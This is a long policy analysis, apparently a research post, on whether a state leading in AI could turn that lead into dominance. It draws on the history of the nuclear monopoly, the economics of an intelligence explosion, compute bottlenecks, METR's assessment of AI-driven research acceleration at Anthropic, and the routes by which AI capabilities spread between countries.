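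### Whether followers would keep pace in an intelligence explosion

The measurements are good evidence that followers currently keep pace with the leader. They are much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because AI progress has been fairly steady during most of the period they cover. At a steady 14 points a year, a rival that stays seven months behind also stays about 8 points behind, so it is hard to tell which gap would persist if progress sped up.

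If progress became ten times as fast, as in the earlier example, it would run at about 140 points a year. A rival that stayed seven months behind would then trail by about 82 points, while a rival that stayed 8 points behind would trail by only three weeks (8 ÷ 140 of a year). The case for a decisive lead assumes a lag of about seven months, and the case for rapid levelling needs one closer to three weeks.

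The pace of AI progress roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, the only large change of pace on record. China's lag had already peaked, at 14 months, and it did not lengthen afterwards. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model was 8.7 points behind in December 2025 and 7.8 points behind in May 2026. This mildly favours the levelling view. But China's late start may explain most of the early lag, and a doubling of speed is only a small test of what a tenfold increase would do.

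Followers have also been able to study the leaders' products because American companies sell access to them. A company undergoing an intelligence explosion might stop selling access, which would leave its rivals with less to copy. Like China in *AI 2027*, those rivals would also gain less than the leader from automating research.

Rapid catch-up would also carry risks. A rival only three weeks behind could probably prevent the leader from dominating it. But if open-weight models followed as closely, Toner's adaptation buffer would also shrink to three weeks, and defenders would have only that long to prepare for each new danger.

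## What the history of nuclear weapons does and does not show

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first atomic test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. That lead was much longer than seven months, yet the United States still could not dictate to its main rival. This looks like strong evidence that a lead in AI would not be decisive, but its strength depends on what the United States could have done with its monopoly.

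### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States could have done less with its nuclear monopoly than most people assume. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* puts the American arsenal at 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The country had fewer than 20 weapons for more than half of the monopoly.

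Those bombs were also not ready to use. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012), officials told President Truman in April 1947 that the stockpile was very small, none of the bombs were assembled, and few people knew how to assemble one. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the weapon, and accuracy was poor. In a 1946 test in the Pacific, a crew that had practised for months missed a bright red battleship by several hundred metres in perfect weather, and the battleship stayed afloat.

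In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the existing plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet spies had been inside the American bomb project since early in the war. Lobner writes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that their work may have made the first Soviet device very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviets still had to make the plutonium, and trouble with the reactor that produced it delayed their test by 18 months, according to an unsigned history on the site Weapons and Warfare.

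The Soviets had help besides espionage. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) lists captured German scientists, information the Americans published after the war, and the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could be made to work. OpenAI's announcement of o1 may similarly have helped its rivals by showing them that such a model could be made to work.

The United States and Britain tried to stop the Soviet programme by cutting off its uranium. They took control of the main foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment for processing the ore. Some of the ore available to the Americans was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. American analysts concluded that a uranium shortage would delay the Soviets for years.

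The analysts had evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported in January 1947 that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead, but the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

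US forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate as the Soviets came closer to building one. In 1946, CIA analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the official Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest that was "remotely possible". The analysts repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test. The forecast implied that the US monopoly would last about eight years, twice as long as it did.

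The next American lead, in hydrogen bombs, was shorter. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* cites CIA historians who count nine months between the first American test of a hydrogen bomb and a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953. That count slightly overstates Soviet progress, because the Soviets did not test a full two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. But Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, argues that the Soviets eventually matched every American advance, including longer-range missiles and greater accuracy, so the United States never kept its superiority for long.

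Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly beyond the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea followed, the last of them in 2006, which makes nine nuclear states after eight decades. South Africa built nuclear weapons but eliminated them in 1990 (USAFacts, *How many nuclear weapons does the US have*), and Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine gave up those on their territory after the Soviet Union broke up. Rich countries such as Germany and Japan could have built a bomb but chose to rely on American protection. This history suggests that the leading state's nearest rival in AI may catch up within a few years, while most states may never do so.

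### What the monopoly won

During the American nuclear monopoly, Stalin didn't act as if the Soviet Union had lost a contest for world power. He tightened Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviets closed the land routes to West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal for almost a year. It also sent B-29s to Britain, but not the modified ones that could carry atomic bombs.

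The American nuclear monopoly may have kept Stalin from doing more. The Soviets did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin or invade Western Europe. It is hard to know whether the bomb was the reason, because Stalin may never have planned an invasion. The CIA's analysts were badly wrong about uranium, but they consistently judged that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury writes that later research has vindicated them.

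Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The American government considered and rejected a preventive war. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, argued that many Americans would find such a war repugnant. It added that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that their army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

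These two arguments correspond to two readings of the period. On one reading, a state could not control a large and determined rival even when it alone had a revolutionary weapon. On the other, the United States had too few bombs to win quickly and was unwilling to try, both on moral grounds and because of the deaths involved, so its monopoly shows little about what a stronger or more ruthless state could do.

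The United States did not stay short of bombs. It had 2,422 nuclear weapons in 1955 and 18,638 in 1960, more than ten times as many as the Soviet Union on the usual estimates. It still did not stop Soviet troops from crushing the Hungarian uprising in 1956, but by then the Soviets could have destroyed several allied cities in return. Because the United States had lost its monopoly by the time it had many bombs, this history does not show what a state would do with both.

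This makes the second reading more convincing as an account of 1945 to 1949. It doesn't follow that a state leading in AI would dominate, because it could face the same two obstacles. It might at first have few of the weapons its superhuman systems could design. Its voters and officials might also refuse to start a war that would kill millions, though a dictatorship might be less reluctant.

### Whether nuclear threats work

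A state might be able to get what it wants by threatening force instead of fighting. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017), which analyses 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each case, one state demanded that another change something, for example by withdrawing from a territory, and threatened to use force if it refused. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

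Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for threats by states without them. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other influences, such as conventional strength and the stakes of the dispute, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so these figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. But Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons helped.

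They think this is because the bomb is a bad tool for getting things from other countries. It can't seize a city without destroying it, and it can't rescue hostages at all. Using it would also provoke an enormous international backlash, and the challenger rarely cares enough about the issue to accept that. North Korea kept the crew of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran kept the American embassy's staff in 1979, because neither seriously expected a nuclear attack over hostages.

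Success rates can be misleading, however. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much. Nuclear states might likewise use their extra power to demand more. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. This only partly answers the objection, because it shows what kind of thing states demanded but not how much of it.

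Kyle Beardsley raises another problem in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*. Ambitious states and states with dangerous neighbours are more likely to build nuclear weapons. These states might also get into harder disputes and so fail more often, even if the weapons helped.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, raise the more basic objection that most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If a state merely happened to own some, its failure is weak evidence about nuclear threats. They make the same objection to studies that reach the opposite conclusion, such as Matthew Kroenig's, which found that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to prevail in a crisis between nuclear states. They find only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with a nuclear threat, however veiled. Three succeeded.

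The first success was the American threat to keep bombing Japan after Hiroshima. The second was over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, though the United States also made concessions. In the third, the Soviet Union got China to return to border talks in 1969. The list contains no American threat between August 1945 and 1962, because Downes and Glaser classify American policy in the Berlin blockade as deterrence, an attempt to prevent an action rather than force one. If they are right, the United States never tested whether its nuclear monopoly could make the Soviet Union back down.

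They attribute the successes to surprise, which matters for AI. Both sides usually know about each other's weapons before a crisis starts, so a state that would give in to a nuclear threat stays out. The states that do enter are determined, so having more weapons doesn't predict who will win. But if a weapon is a surprise, the target hasn't been able to take it into account, and a large advantage should help. Their main example is Japan. A government that suddenly revealed a superintelligence with military uses would also surprise its rivals, so it might do better than the average nuclear state did. Japan is weak evidence for this, though, because it had already nearly lost the war and the Soviet Union attacked it in the same week as the atomic bombings.

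AI might also be easier to use than nuclear weapons. A state could disable an enemy's air defences by hacking, or seize a port with robots without killing everyone in it. If nuclear threats fail because nobody believes them, threats to use AI in these ways wouldn't fail for that reason. But threats often fail even when the target has good reason to believe them. Iraq in 1990, Serbia in 1998 and Afghanistan in 2001 all rejected demands from the United States, which had vastly superior conventional forces and then attacked them. These cases suggest that a state with superior AI would still have to fight at least some of the time.

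### A wonder weapon or a slow shift in power

AI could change the balance of power in several ways, and nuclear weapons are a good guide to only one of them, the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to respond. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, distinguishes this from a systemic shift in power, in which AI gradually changes how productive, inventive and well governed countries are. He draws on a paper that he and Joel Predd wrote for the research organisation RAND.

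Nuclear weapons are a good analogy if AI produces a wonder weapon. A single test in New Mexico revealed a new kind of power, a small group of specialists could use it, and the first state to have it did not need to reorganise its economy. If AI instead brings a systemic shift, the
better analogy is electricity, where the gains come late and go to countries with enough engineers and adaptable firms, as Ding and Dafoe found for armed forces. A lead of a few months could be very important with a wonder weapon, but it would hardly matter in a shift that takes decades.

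The same AI could both provide a wonder weapon and change the economy. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. A government could use the model to find flaws in a rival's military networks, which might give it a wonder weapon within weeks. Businesses could use the model to rewrite their software, which would change the economy over years.

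| | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Destruction and deterrence | Almost every sector | Almost every sector, including weapons research |
| Effect | Sudden | Gradual, over decades | Gradual so far, but perhaps sudden later |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Capital, equipment and engineers | Advanced chips, power and researchers |
| Concealment | Plants are hard to hide and tests reveal themselves | Little reason to hide it | Data centres are hard to hide, but not what runs in them |
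| Main developers | Governments | Companies | Companies |
| How it spreads | State programmes, spying and help from allies | Trade, training and imitation | Sales, open-weight models, distillation and theft |
| What adoption requires | Bombers or missiles and a few specialists | New machines, new factory layouts and many engineers | Little for simple uses, but reorganised work for the largest gains |

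AI resembles electricity in most rows of the table, but some of its most important features match neither electricity nor nuclear weapons. One is that it is easy to copy. The Soviets had the design of the American bomb and still had to spend years building reactors and processing ore. A country that bought dynamos still had to rebuild its factories. But a state that stole the trained parameters of an AI model could run it the same day, if it already had the data centres. A leading state could also make thousands of copies of its own best model at once so, at least for hacking, it might not need years to build a usable arsenal, as the United States did after 1945.

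AI also lacks an equivalent of the nuclear test. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet explosion within days, so the United States soon knew its monopoly was over. A company or government that trained a much better model could keep quiet about it. Rivals would then have to guess how far behind they were, and some well-informed people guessed badly about Soviet progress.

Agreements to limit AI would be harder to check than nuclear agreements. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible facilities and few civilian uses. Military and civilian AI can be practically identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states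 and companies form a cartel that makes military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by using special hardware.

Finally, AI may be able to improve itself. If it can, the histories of nuclear weapons and electricity are not good guides to how long a lead would last, because neither technology could design better versions of itself or invent new uses for itself.

### How people use the comparison now

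*Situational Awareness* compares superintelligence to the start of the atomic era, when, it claims, those who had the new weapon had "complete dominance over those who don't". The United States did not have complete dominance between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with the bomb. Aschenbrenner makes a stronger case for copying the later bargain in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with peaceful nuclear technology. But he describes that bargain as resting ultimately on American military power. The Soviet Union helped to write the 1968 treaty behind it, and five countries already had the bomb by then. The bargain is therefore a better precedent for a deal between rivals than for rules that a victor imposes.

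Several contributors to the 2025 volume are more sceptical of the comparison. Sarah Kreps describes AGI as "cognitive infrastructure", not merely a weapon. She thinks it could reduce misunderstandings between states by improving their predictions. James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons created. He worries more that it will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 point about enriched uranium is another reason to reject the comparison.

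The disagreement affects the debate over selling advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At Davos the following month, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, treats AI chips much more like a general-purpose technology, such as the dynamo, than like a weapons material, such as plutonium. He had already called the American restrictions a failure in 2025. He argues that they push China to develop its own chips, and that the United States gains more when the world's developers, including Chinese ones, build on American technology.

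Amodei's comparison of chips to nuclear weapons overstates how dangerous a chip is. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city on the day it arrives, while chips have harmless uses and are dangerous only in large numbers and with the right software. Uranium ore is a closer match, and the attempt to deny it to the Soviet Union failed. But the Soviets needed only enough uranium for a few bombs to have a deterrent, and a larger American supply could not take that away. AI has no such threshold, since a country with half as many chips can still run half as many AI systems doing research. Restrictions that would never stop China from building advanced AI might therefore still keep it behind.

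Washington's uranium restrictions also misled its own analysts, who were so sure the Soviets were short of ore that they discounted the calcium from Bitterfeld. Washington could make the same mistake with China if it judged Chinese progress mainly by the number of chips it believes China has.

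## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough to multiply a lead

The usual argument that one state could gain a decisive lead depends on an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

AI research might not speed itself up enough to multiply a lead. Better AI gets more research done, but research becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each improvement raises research output by more than it makes the next improvement harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the difficulty has grown faster than the output, and steady progress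 has needed more and more researchers.

Suppose an AI company's first round of improvement takes six months, and a rival follows the same path six months later. In the accelerating case, each round raises research output by 50 percent and the next takes 30 percent more work, so the second round takes 5.2 months (6 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5). In the slowing case, the two percentages are swapped.

| | Accelerating case | Slowing case |
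|---|---|---|
| Gain in research output per round | 50% | 30% |
| Extra work the next round needs | 30% | 50% |
| Length of first round | 6 months | 6 months |
| Length of second round | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Length of tenth round | 1.7 months | 21.8 months |
| Lead after one round | 1 round | 1 round |
| Lead after ten rounds | 3.1 rounds | 0.3 rounds |

The rival is always six months behind, but that gap grows to three rounds of progress in the accelerating case and shrinks to about a quarter of a round in the slowing case.

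*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can also be rapid without feeding on itself. If AI made research ten times faster once, and the pace then held steady for seven months, the seven-month lead in the earlier example would still grow to about 82 points. A large lead could therefore arise even if an endless explosion is impossible.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

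*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. It could write better AI software, including training algorithms and artificial training data. It could design better chips by taking over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Finally, robots could build and run chip factories, which would supply more chips to train the AI that designs better robots.

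They expect AI to take over the software work first, because AI companies have direct access to their own researchers' work. By contrast, much knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice, and robotics has advanced slowly.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
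| Chip technology | Many months to print a stock of new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The probabilities apply only if AI already does all the work in the loop, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column refers to effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson and colleagues call all these numbers very rough.

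Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software progress alone will accelerate at about even. Acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to yield more than one doubling of software progress, and they cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chip research has done better, with about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. Robots that could build more robots would need hardly any further improvement to pass the threshold, since twice as many robots can build twice as many. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 percent when robot production is included.

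These loops would also distribute power differently. A software explosion needs only existing chips and algorithms, so it could happen inside a single American company. If faster progress also required better chips, the United States would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it required new factories, mines and power stations too, many more countries would take part. China and the Gulf states might do especially well because they can expand their industry quickly.

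So the fastest kind of explosion is also the one most likely to leave a single state dominant, but only if software improves enough before progress slows. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that software would improve about a thousandfold and then slow down, which they estimate equals one jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4. The leader would then be about one generation ahead when it had to start waiting for chips and factories, and its rivals could use the wait to catch up.

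Training time also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. If each full training run takes three months, a leader seven months ahead could finish only two before its rival reached the same starting point. Gaining 82 points in that time would require about 35 points every three months, nearly as much as the whole advance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Companies can improve a model much faster after its main training run, and AI researchers might find ways to shorten the run itself. Even so, a tenfold speed-up is a lot to expect in the first seven months.

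### Whether a shortage of compute would stop it

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which use chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might be stuck waiting for chips. But they might also choose their experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what people now learn from large ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above one, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and a software explosion is possible. If it is below one, research effort reaches a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human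 researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

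But the best models also grew, so experiments close to their size became more expensive even though the price of compute fell. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

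The study therefore supports either side, depending on whether researchers need large experiments or just a lot of compute. The data can't settle which they need. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many salaries from sources such as job postings, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. They also assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs, which is nine times as much compute for research as for training.

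Such an error would matter little if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year. But if the true ratio changed over time, the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they can't show whether a superhuman researcher would need fewer experiments.

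Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out more by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Compute could also limit progress after researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, a company that found much better algorithms might still need more chips to benefit from them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept building larger data centres, and they might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

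Work that only humans can do sets another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that a group could do with unlimited compute:

R = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is between zero and one, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. If σ is close to zero, research can speed up at most about tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. A few remaining human tasks would therefore prevent unlimited acceleration but not necessarily a very large speed-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

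A compute bottleneck wouldn't necessarily help the countries that are behind. It would slow everyone down and so reduce the value of a seven-month lead. But it would also make success depend more on how many chips a country has, and the United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from AI companies. In August, Anthropic published a report that put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up above twofold plausible.

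METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, then spent 11 weeks investigating. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and internal staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

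METR thought that AI probably caused most of this acceleration by October 2026. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80 percent. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that a recent jump in ability might instead come from an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. METR is confident that compute did not start growing faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation.

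Outsiders have to take METR's word for much of this argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which is a reasonable motive for withholding them.

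METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is weakened by the fact that METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI working by itself would soon contribute more.

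The result is much higher than some experts expected. Zvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result roughly matches *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI makes algorithmic progress three times as fast in January 2027. *AI 2027* assumes that half of AI progress normally comes from algorithms and half from compute. On that assumption, if compute kept growing at its usual rate, algorithmic progress had to triple for overall progress to double (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone made algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast.

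Doubling the pace of AI progress would still have a modest effect on the balance of power. If the recent pace of 14 points a year doubled, a seven-month lead would amount to about 16 points instead of 8. That is a serious gap, but much smaller than the 82 points a tenfold speed-up would bring. METR's finding also covers only well-specified tasks at one company. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI progress might accelerate on "narrow" work, such as improving software, where a computer can check the result, without accelerating on the broader work that matters to an economy. Hacking has some of the features of narrow work, unlike commanding an army.

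The investigation also supports Epoch AI's warning that public comparisons leave out the leading companies' private models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

A doubling could lead to ever-faster progress or be a one-time increase, depending on how much each further gain in ability adds to research.

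Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch index to estimate roughly what it would take for the feedback to sustain itself. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled every year, so doubling the effort roughly doubled the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To sustain the feedback, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

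They compared this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to an increase of about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the true increase per point even smaller. But they think the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

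Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 ÷ 9). The gap between these estimates shows that the strength of the feedback, which is the key quantity, is very uncertain. Naam wrote before METR published its findings, and he accepts that he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

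More recent surveys at Anthropic suggest the feedback is getting stronger. Employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a real doubling of productivity would pass the threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5.

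These numbers may be unreliable, because they come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a controlled trial, METR (2026) found that the AI of early 2025 made experienced programmers take 19 percent longer to complete their tasks. When some of the same programmers took part in a later trial, AI seemed to cut the time by 18 percent, though the result was also consistent with no effect. The later trial probably understates the benefit, because it left out some of the tasks and programmers AI would have helped most.

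Counting code is also an imperfect way to measure productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he inferred that AI had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive overall. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The most telling comparison may be between the reported 12-fold gain in productivity and the doubling in the pace of progress. Some of the difference may be due to delay, because the newest model has had little time to affect its successors, and some is probably due to exaggeration. But if much of the reported gain is real, most of it is not speeding up the development of better models, perhaps because researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. That would be an early sign of the bottleneck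 that sceptics predict.

### What the forecasts can tell us

Forecasts of AI progress that seem to disagree are often about different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. In 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

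Clark's number doesn't necessarily imply faster progress. AI might be able to build its own successor, but if the process is slow, expensive or short of chips, effective compute might not grow three times as fast. Human researchers using AI could also triple the pace before AI can do the whole job. The METR survey is also more than a year old, and its participants had not seen the acceleration at Anthropic.

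Other dates are goals or extrapolations rather than probabilities. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend could easily slow down before then, because the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

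If Clark's 60 percent estimate for 2028 is right, and Davidson and colleagues are right that fully automated software research has a 50 percent chance of accelerating, the chance of both is about 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5). That figure leaves out regulation and doesn't show who would benefit. An American company might automate its research seven months before a Chinese one, or three weeks before, and the consequences for the balance of power would be very different even if the technology arrived on the same date.

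Kokotajlo came closer to that question in 2019, when he estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project could take over the world. But he was writing about projects rather than states, and he later withdrew part of the argument behind the estimate. A more useful forecast would give the best American model's expected lead over the best Chinese one, in both months and capability, when AI first does most AI research. It would also have to include both sides' unreleased models.

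## Whether a leading state could keep its AI from spreading

A country whose AI improved itself rapidly would gain a lasting lead only if its rivals couldn't copy the results. Most measurements put Chinese companies four to eight months behind American ones, although the Chinese companies have far less computing power. They must therefore be learning from American discoveries, making their own, or both. A follower can learn from a leader in at least six ways, and none of them gives it everything it needs.

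| Route | What the follower gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published results and hints | Knowledge of what works, so fewer failed experiments | The details, and the chips to apply them |
| Staff who change employer | Practical know-how, including what failed | Anything their old employer discovers after they leave |
| Open-weight models | A complete model to run and modify | The data and methods behind it |
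| Distillation | Many examples of a stronger model's work | Any ability the leader doesn't sell |
| Theft of model weights | The leader's model itself | Chips to run many copies, and the means to build the next model |
| Paid access | Use of the model | Control, since the seller can cut it off |

It is hard for a free country to control where AI companies' staff work. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so employees carry unpublished discoveries from one company to another. This doesn't take the discoveries to China, but several companies soon hold each one, and a foreign rival needs a leak from only one of them.

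A follower would gain the most at once by stealing the model's weights. A model the size of Kimi K3 fills about 2.8 terabytes, which would take two and a half days to copy over a 100-megabit connection. If the company limited its data centre's outgoing connection to one megabit per second, the theft would take more than eight months, and the model would probably be out of date by then. A limit that strict is practical only for a model the company keeps to itself, because sending answers to millions of customers requires a faster connection. It also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, and the Soviet Union learned the design of the American atomic bomb through spies rather than intercepted messages.

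### The accusations of distillation

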